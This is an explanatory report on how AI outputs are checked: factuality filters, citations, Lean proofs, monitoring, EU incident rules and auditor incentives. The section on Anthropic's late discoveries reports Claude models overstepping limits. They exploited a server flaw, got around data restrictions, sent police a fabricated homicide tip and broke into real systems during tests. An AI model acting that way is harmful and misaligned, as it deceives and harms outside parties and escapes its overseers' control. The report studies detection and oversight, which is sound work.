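A discharge summary could be written in too many ways to list, so conformal prediction needs adapting. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split a text into separate claims, score each for confidence and delete those below a threshold. One way to score a claim is to generate several more answers to the same request and count how many support it.

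To set the threshold, the hospital might take 99 past drafts whose claims doctors had checked and find, for each draft, the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim. For a 90% guarantee, it would use the 90th-lowest of these 99 thresholds. A new draft filtered at that threshold would have at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims, on average over drafts. In tests on short biographies, factual questions and mathematics problems, Mohri and Hashimoto could guarantee 80% to 90% correctness while keeping most of the original text.

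A guarantee at that level would not help the hospital, because 98% of its drafts are already free of material error. It would need a guarantee of 99% or more. Even with 999 checked drafts, only about 20 would contain material errors, and the threshold would depend entirely on how the model had scored the false claims in those 20.

Deleting claims also doesn't prevent omissions. An empty answer would satisfy the guarantee, and a filter that deletes a true but low-scoring statement that the patient is allergic to penicillin introduces a material error.

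In later work, *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) improves the scoring so that the filter deletes fewer true claims. It also lets the promised level vary, so the answer to a difficult question might come with a 70% promise instead of losing most of its content. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles and colleagues, 2025) deals with arguments in which deleting one step can leave the next without support. On mathematical reasoning problems, its method reached 90% correctness, under a stricter definition that requires the remaining steps to be supported, while keeping at least 80% of the claims. All these promises, like those for doses, are averages over cases and depend on new cases resembling the old ones.

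### What a citation secures

Many AI systems search for documents before they answer and cite those documents in the answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A citation lets the reader check the answer. If each sentence in a discharge summary linked to an entry in the patient's notes, a doctor could check a dose in seconds.

A cited source may not support the sentence it accompanies. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check the answers of four AI search engines. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Answers that people rated as more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, so readers could not judge the citations by how good an answer seemed.

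Medical answers had similar problems. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, tested seven models on 800 questions. They used an automatic checker and compared its results with doctors' judgements. Between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies and may cite more accurately, but a buyer would have to measure this again. An automatic checker would need the same corrections as any other automatic grader.

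Some models have also cited sources that do not exist, including in court filings. A program can catch many of these by looking up each reference. Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder because someone has to read the source and judge what it shows. Even then, the source can be wrong, as it was when the nurse mistyped the dose. Checking citations also cannot show what the summary left out.

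Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations but point out that the incentive to guess remains. If a search finds nothing useful and the benchmark gives no credit for "I don't know", inventing an answer still gives the model its best chance of scoring.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write both a statement and its proof. A core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated axioms, regardless of who wrote it or how confident they were. For that statement, the check rules out mistakes in reasoning that a human referee might miss.

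On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them a day later, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on a construction that the same error broke.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean. This fits the view that Lean catches such errors, but it is weak evidence because all three withdrawals go back to one mistake. If that mistake had fallen on a manuscript at random, there would have been a 55% chance that the manuscript had no code. The better reason for confidence is that Lean's kernel would reject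 a proof in which a wrong sign made a step fail.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. Xena illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the two-line version is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any attempted proof.

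A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. If someone defines a type of object so strictly that none exist, any claim about all such objects is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Only reading the definitions or testing them some other way can reveal that the theorem applies to nothing.

Code can also prove a different result from the one in the paper's title. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. In one manuscript, the model offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code does not establish the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the code as covering "many of the proofs" and promises more. But a reader who sees "checked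 in Lean" beside a title could easily assume that the check covered the main result.

Comparing a formal statement with its ordinary meaning can take a lot of work. In October the company Axiom Math published a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. To understand what the code proves, a reader has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Xena considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

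A reader also has to run the check. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and the same author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided access to a 96-core machine, on which the code compiled. As a further precaution, a reader can confirm that the proof contains no added axioms and no unproved placeholders, which Lean permits with a warning. For many of the OpenAI manuscripts, nobody had completed all the recommended tests by mid-November, although the author saw no reason to expect failures.

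The kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers. It was produced with AI help and passed Lean's check by exploiting a flaw. The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report with a minimal example, according to their account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a separately written checker called nanoda did not have the same flaw, but Kumar showed that a proof could pass both checkers by also exploiting an unrelated bug in nanoda. Running two checkers therefore makes a false proof much less likely to pass, but not impossible. Both examples were deliberate attacks, and an ordinary mistake such as a wrong sign would be very unlikely to pass even one checker.

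In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, leading Lean experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into formal languages but advise against rushing, because doing it badly could cause lasting damage. Later proofs build on earlier definitions, so an unnoticed mistake in a shared definition could change the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

Outside mathematics, most of what people want to know has no formal statement that could be proved. Whether a summary is true depends on what happened to the patient, and no set of axioms contains that. The hospital could still use proof for a narrower purpose. It could have an ordinary program, rather than the language model, copy the list of medicines from the patient's electronic record, and ask the provider to prove that the program never changes a dose. This would guarantee that the part of the letter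 where errors may be most dangerous matches the record, but not that the record is correct.

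## What does monitoring after release catch, and how late?

The hospital's October test covered version 4.2 of the model and that month's patients. By March the hospital may have a new ward, new staff and a new version of the model, so it will have to keep checking drafts to know whether 2% still contain a material error.

### The monitoring loop

Monitoring repeats five steps. Staff sample recent outputs, find the right answers, and compare the error rate with a baseline, such as the 2% from October. If the rate is too high to be due to chance, they raise an alarm. Then someone must act, perhaps by returning to the previous version or having a second doctor check every draft until they find the cause.

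The purpose is to detect drift, which at the hospital could start in several ways:

- **The inputs change.** The hospital opens a children's ward, and the model receives notes unlike those in its tests. Statisticians call this data drift or covariate shift.
- **The meaning of the inputs changes.** Nurses start recording doses per day instead of per tablet. The notes look the same as before, but "50 mg" now means something else. This is concept drift.
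- **The system changes.** The provider replaces version 4.2 with 4.3, or rewrites the instructions the model receives with each set of notes.
- **The users change.** Doctors who have come to trust the model write shorter notes, which leave out details it needs.

Software can spot some of these changes within hours, without needing correct answers, by tracking things like the length of the notes or the share that mention children. But unusual notes don't always lead to more errors, and the switch to daily doses could cause many errors without making the notes look unusual. Someone has to check drafts to measure the error rate.

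### How long a doubling can go unnoticed

Suppose the doctors check 200 randomly chosen drafts a month. At a 2% error rate they find four errors on average, but chance will sometimes produce more, so the hospital sets its alarm at nine. A false alarm occurs in about 2% of months, or roughly once every four years.

Now suppose the error rate doubles to 4%. The doctors find an average of eight errors a month, one below the alarm threshold. The chance of finding nine or more in a month is about 41%, so the alarm will probably not go off in the first month, and there is a 21% chance it won't go off in the first three. The average wait is 1 / 0.41, or about two and a half months. At 200 extra wrong drafts a month, about 490 accumulate before the alarm goes off.

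The alarm doesn't identify those drafts either. In two and a half months the model would write about 980 wrong drafts, counting the ones it would have produced anyway, and the doctors' samples would contain about 20 of them.

A smaller rise can do more damage because it takes longer to detect. If the error rate went from 2% to 3%, the alarm would go off in only 15% of months, and the average wait would be 6.7 months. At 100 extra errors a month, about 670 would accumulate by the time the alarm went off.

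Checking more drafts shortens the wait. In the table below, the alarm level rises with the sample size to keep false alarms to about 2% of months or fewer, and a doctor spends ten minutes checking each draft.

| Drafts checked a month | Alarm at | Chance of catching a rise from 2% to 4%, each month | Average wait | Extra wrong drafts before the alarm | Doctors' time a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
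| 200 | 9 errors | 41% | 2.5 months | 490 | 33 hours |
| 400 | 15 errors | 64% | 1.6 months | 310 | 67 hours |
| 1,000 | 30 errors | 96% | 1 month | 210 | 167 hours |

Checking 1,000 drafts instead of 200 would avoid about 280 wrong drafts each time the error rate doubled. If that happened once every two years, the hospital would spend about 3,200 extra hours of doctors' time, or more than 11 hours for each wrong draft avoided. Those hours might be better spent reviewing drafts for patients with complicated stays.

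A cheaper option is to lower the alarm threshold to eight errors. That raises the monthly chance of catching the doubling to 55% and cuts the average wait to 1.8 months, but false alarms then occur in 5% of months. If investigations keep finding nothing, staff may stop taking the alarm seriously.

An automatic grader can detect a rise in errors much faster. The grader described earlier, which flags 80% of wrong drafts and 3% of correct ones, gave a poor estimate of the error rate, but it can check all 10,000 drafts. When the error rate doubles, the number of flagged drafts rises from about 454 a month to 608, an increase that would usually be noticeable within a week or two.

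This works only while the grader's accuracy stays the same. If a new template led the grader to flag 4.5% of correct drafts instead of 3%, the count would rise to about 601 with no change in the model. If the grader became worse at spotting errors, a real doubling of errors might barely raise the count. The grader is therefore most useful for deciding when doctors should check an extra batch.

### When the right answer comes late or never

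These waiting times hold only if the doctors know the right answers at the end of each month. They can check by then whether the output is faithful to the notes, but they may learn of an error in the notes themselves only when the family doctor phones or the patient returns to hospital. If the hospital relied on follow-up calls that took six weeks, the average delay would grow from two and a half months to about four.

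Operators of some AI systems never learn whether certain decisions were correct. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it cannot observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If its credit-scoring model began rejecting too many good applicants, the repayment records might even improve.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the lack of timely right answers as one of many obstacles. The report draws on three workshops with practitioners in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One of those papers describes right answers after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Workshop participants also asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted agreed thresholds for when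 a deviation should trigger a review. Without a baseline, the hospital could find eight errors in a month and not know whether that was normal.

Monitoring is also expensive, especially when people have to check outputs or an agent's tasks are long, and organisations struggle to hire people who know what to measure. Vendors release new features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them. Logs may be scattered across companies' systems, and privacy law can prevent those companies from sharing them.

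Asking users to report errors is cheaper but unreliable. One participant said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

Monitoring may achieve little even when it finds an anomaly. Participants told NIST that it was often unclear what to do next or who was responsible for fixing the problem. They also saw few incentives for companies to report incidents, and the literature noted the lack of a central body to receive the reports. The NIST report collects practitioners' views, so it is good evidence of what makes monitoring hard but does not measure how common each problem is or how long errors go undetected.

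### What the EU AI Act will require

Once the EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 72 will require providers to monitor those systems after sale. Providers must follow a written plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, so that they can tell whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks, but the article sets no sample size, frequency or alarm level, so plans to check 200 or 1,000 outputs a month could both comply.

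Much of the data will have to come from deployers. Under Article 26, they must monitor the system according to its instructions and tell the provider about risks and serious incidents.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. A serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
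- serious harm to property or the environment
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. For AI systems that are medical devices, providers instead report most incidents under device law, which has similar deadlines.

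These deadlines limit how long a company can wait to report an incident it knows of, but not how long it takes to notice one. If a patient falls seriously ill in March and nobody traces the illness to a wrong dose in a discharge summary until September, a report later that month could still be on time. A rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% would also not count as a serious incident unless one of the extra errors seriously harmed someone.

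### Anthropic's late discoveries

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a problem that took far longer to notice than to report. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models acting on real websites in ways their testers had not intended. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on paid or protected data, and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

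On 18 July, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and asked the public for tips through a Philadelphia police form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

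Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic discovered it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company notified the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

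Almost 90% of the delay therefore came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A 15-day limit starting at discovery, like the EU's, would have made no difference. Anthropic had the record all along, but keeping a log helps catch a problem only if a person or program looks for it.

An earlier incident took longer to find. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these incidents but missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the fourth incident, which dated from January, in that set at least six months later, in August, while preparing material for an outside review by the evaluation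 organisation METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but finding four known cases is a weak test of a search. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four, and a higher chance if its designers had tuned it on them.

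Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, and will keep it off until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. All these incidents happened in Anthropic's own tests, where it controlled the model and held the transcripts. A hospital that buys a model has less access, so it would probably have even more trouble detecting a similar problem.

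### Continuous audit and findings that expire

Periodic audits work best for things that change slowly. If the provider releases a new version every month, the hospital will have used 12 versions by the time the auditors return a year later. Frequent updates also weaken the hospital's own monitoring. If the hospital checks one batch of 200 drafts a month, it checks only one batch from each version, so a version with twice the usual error rate has a 59% chance of being replaced before it sets off an alarm.

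Releasing each version gradually would limit the damage. If the hospital first used a new version for 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly drafts, and checked 200 of those, a doubled error rate would add 20 wrong drafts a month instead of 200. The hospital would take about as long to detect the increase, but the model would have written about 50 extra wrong drafts by then instead of 490. Gradual release would not prevent drift caused by changes in the patients, the notes or the doctors.

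Agents are harder still to audit periodically, because they choose their own steps and can use tools or websites that no tester anticipated. An organisation may also run many short-lived agents, some of which finish before an auditor can review them. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that there are too few auditors and too little time to review each agent. They examined 13 AI audit frameworks and found that they relied on documents and lacked the automation and continuous monitoring that agents require.

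Their alternative comes from cybersecurity, where software continuously checks whether a company's protections are working. Lupo and colleagues would break each broad claim about an AI system into small pass-or-fail tests that software can run. The results would feed into an overall status for the system and for the organisation, so one failed test could immediately undermine the claim it was meant to support. They demonstrated the method on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, using the Australian government's guidelines for AI. Their framework reached the "posture-ready" level on their benchmark, but they had designed both the framework and the benchmark, so the result is little evidence of how many problems the framework would catch in practice.

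Continuous checking works better for claims about process than for claims about rates. Software could confirm every hour that each summary has a signature and that the hospital is still using version 4.2, but checking that the error rate is still 2% requires correct answers, which may take weeks to arrive. A dashboard could therefore show every test as passed during the two and a half months in which a doubled error rate went unnoticed.

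Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors periodically review things that change slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as the system's configuration. This combination would complement their proposal that audit findings expire when the conditions behind them no longer hold.

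An expiry rule can work faster than an error count because nobody has to know the right answers to apply it. If the hospital's 2% figure is valid only for version 4.2, it expires the day the provider installs version 4.3, before the new version has made any errors. But someone has to notice that the conditions have changed. A new version is easy to spot if the provider changes the version number with every update, but nobody may think to tell the auditor that nurses have started recording doses per day.

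The conditions also must not be too strict or too loose. If every small update cancelled the finding, a hospital with monthly releases would need a new 1,000-draft test each month to have a valid error rate. The auditor could instead keep the finding valid after minor updates that pass an automatic test. The hospital would then rely on that test to catch any minor update that made the model worse.

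## What have AI audits found in practice, and who checks the auditors?

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor examine the software every year. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Researchers and state officials have since studied the audits and the city's enforcement.

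### What the impact ratio measures

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate among the groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hiring tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

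American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by posting that figure, although the employer may be breaking other discrimination laws.

The ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good candidates. A program that tossed a coin for each applicant would advance about half of the men and half of the women. Its impact ratio would be close to 1, yet it would reject about half of the best applicants. To find out whether a tool chooses well, an employer would have to compare its choices with other evidence of ability, such as later job performance, and the law does not require that.

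Even as a measure of fairness, the ratio can mislead. For tools that give applicants a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, for a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 5 / 15, or 0.33, but the published audit would still show a ratio of 1.

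### How many employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices for 13 (about 3%).

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have posted an audit that the students did not find. The law also gives employers great freedom to decide whether it applies to them. It covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that weights a tool's score at 40%, and an interview and references at 30% each, is therefore covered, but another could use the same tool, weight all three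 equally and not need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a posted audit might help the people suing. Good results may therefore be overrepresented among published audits. In the 13 distinct reports the students found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

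### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for every audit published under the law, because the city keeps no central collection of them. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. That figure is compatible with the students' 96%, since a single report can contain dozens of ratios.

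Missing data were a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those people out of the calculation. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 25 applicants did not state their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 125, or 32%, and their impact ratio would be 0.64 instead of 0.8. If the tool had advanced all 25, the ratio would be 1.04.

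Gerchick and colleagues calculated this range for every audit that disclosed enough information, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports did so. In some of these audits, the auditors made up the scores with a random-number function, so the results don't show how the tool scores people. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore post an audit that includes data from few or none of its own applicants.

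One auditing firm reported that tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool.

### How well the city checked the audits

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called that enforcement "ineffective", according to a law firm's summary of the review, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Even if half of these did not hold up under a full investigation, the department would have missed most of the rest.

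The department relied mainly on public complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

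The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly and consult the city's technology office, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt, whose employer sells these audits, expect more consistent enforcement if the department keeps its promises.

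The department has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities. More staff could help the department check posted audits, but the law would still require only impact ratios and leave employers to decide whether it applies to them.

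### How scope, criteria and payment can bias a result

New York's law at least fixes the formula, whereas in a voluntary audit the company under examination may negotiate what the auditor looks at and how. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information, usually under contracts that are not made public.

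A narrow scope can make an accurate result misleading. If the hospital's provider hired an auditor to test only the drafts for simple stays, the auditor would correctly report an error rate of about 1%, half the hospital's overall rate.

The choice of criteria can have the same effect. New York's formula divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined contained a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose a small third group in the example had a selection rate of 60%. Compared with that group, the women's ratio would be 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the auditor left the group out and compared the women with the men, the ratio would be 0.8, which passes.

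When a company picks and pays its own auditor, the results can become biased without anyone lying. Suppose five honest firms differ in how strictly they define a material error, so they would report error rates from 1.5% to 2.5% for the same drafts. A provider that hires the most lenient firm can advertise 1.5%. The other four lose the contract and may be more lenient next time.

### The Gujarat experiment

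The strongest evidence about auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly outside audits of highly polluting factories since 1996, and the factories choose and pay their auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system.

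Under the existing rules, the regulator certified audit teams and reassessed them every two years. No firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably reported measurements they had never taken.

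The study covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half to the new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, or back-checks, typically about ten days later.
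- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Near the end of the experiment, engineers also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' honesty under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit in 29% of cases. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they looked compliant without being suspiciously good. Under the new system, auditors made such false reports in about 6% of cases, a drop of 80%.

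Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at factories under the new system, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still take a bribe. They also report some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting in the second year.

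### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but the conflict of interest they studied also exists outside Gujarat. They cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. An AI auditor that depends on its client for repeat work faces a similar conflict of interest.

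Back-checks should work well for audits that measure error rates. Suppose an auditor grades 1,000 of the hospital's drafts and wrongly passes ten that contain material errors. If a second team regrades 200 of the drafts at random, there is an 89% chance that the sample will include at least one of the ten. The second team would have an advantage over Gujarat's engineers, because logged drafts stay the same while pollution levels can change within ten days. One missed error could be an honest mistake, but the regulator could see by comparing many audits which firms keep missing errors in their clients' favour.

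Judgements are harder to back-check than measurements. If an auditor concludes that a company's safety controls are adequate, a second auditor has no reading to repeat and might honestly disagree. The AI Assurance Levels don't solve this problem, because they mainly indicate how hard it would be for a company to deceive its auditor, whereas Gujarat's auditors took part in the deception.

Assigning auditors at random would also be difficult for the most advanced AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of broadly similar factories, whereas only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, and an auditor needs specialised skills and permission to see closely guarded secrets. It would be easier for ordinary products, such as hiring tools or medical writing software, which have many buyers and could have many qualified auditors.

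Finally, Gujarat's regulator could fine factories, close them or have their electricity cut off. More honest audits led to less pollution because the factories had reason to fear the results. New York's law has no minimum impact ratio, so a more honest audit might not make an employer change its hiring tool.

### The White House accord

The companies developing the most advanced AI in the United States have promised to hire auditors, although no law requires them to. President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

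The two-page document describes four layers of checks. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models during training and use for risks such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical threats. An internal team should check that those controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess them too. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

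Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026). Each will also form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by then. By 31 January 2027, each is due to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a board committee meeting. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

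Under these deadlines, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess. The company will also write those standards itself, so they may be too vague to serve as suitable criteria for the audit, or so weak that the company can easily meet them.

The hospital would learn little about its discharge summaries from even a rigorous audit under the accord, because the audit examines whether a company's safety controls work, not how often its models make mistakes in ordinary use.

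### The critics, and the case for starting voluntarily

The accord does not define independence or say how companies should handle conflicts of interest. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business relationships and outside review of their work. But he calls the accord encouraging, because AI companies have mostly evaluated their own technology until now.

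Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules. It argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Established audit firms could gain business from strict entry rules, so both critics have a financial interest in such rules. But the Gujarat study supports the warning about undercutting, since auditors there competed so hard on price that the average fee did not cover the cost of the necessary measurements.

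The argument for starting with voluntary audits is that nobody yet knows how to write good rules. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, an overview by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026), a digital rights non-profit, notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. There is also little agreement about which risks matter most. A law written too early could lock in a poor measure, as happened in New York. The city enacted its law in late 2021, delayed it twice, and ended up requiring a ratio that random decisions would pass. Voluntary audits let companies and auditors try out methods now, and Mascellino reports that the accord allows its measures to be turned into law later.

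That argument is convincing for audit methods but much less so for independence. A company can disclose who the auditor is, what it pays them, what they may examine and whether they worked on the controls without any new testing technique. If the six companies published those facts with their first audits, outsiders could begin to judge how independent the auditors are. Gujarat's experience also suggests that independence will not develop by itself, because the old system still produced unreliable reports after more than a decade.

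### Ways to supervise the auditors

Accreditation is the most familiar remedy. ISO/IEC 42006 already gives accreditation bodies a standard to check certifiers against, and Brundage and colleagues propose a separate programme for auditors of the most advanced AI, with several tiers and specialist endorsements. Accreditation can keep out people who lack the skills to test a model, but it does less about incentives. Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they needed relevant degrees and certification from the regulator.

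An "auditor of auditors" would examine the audits themselves. Brundage and colleagues want one for AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation that the United States created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The Board decides which firms may audit listed companies, investigates those firms and can fine them. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could also repeat a random share of auditors' tests, even if companies still chose and paid their auditors. Such back-checks were part of the package that worked in Gujarat.

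Brundage and colleagues also propose rules on that relationship. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before starting work. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors but do not settle on one.

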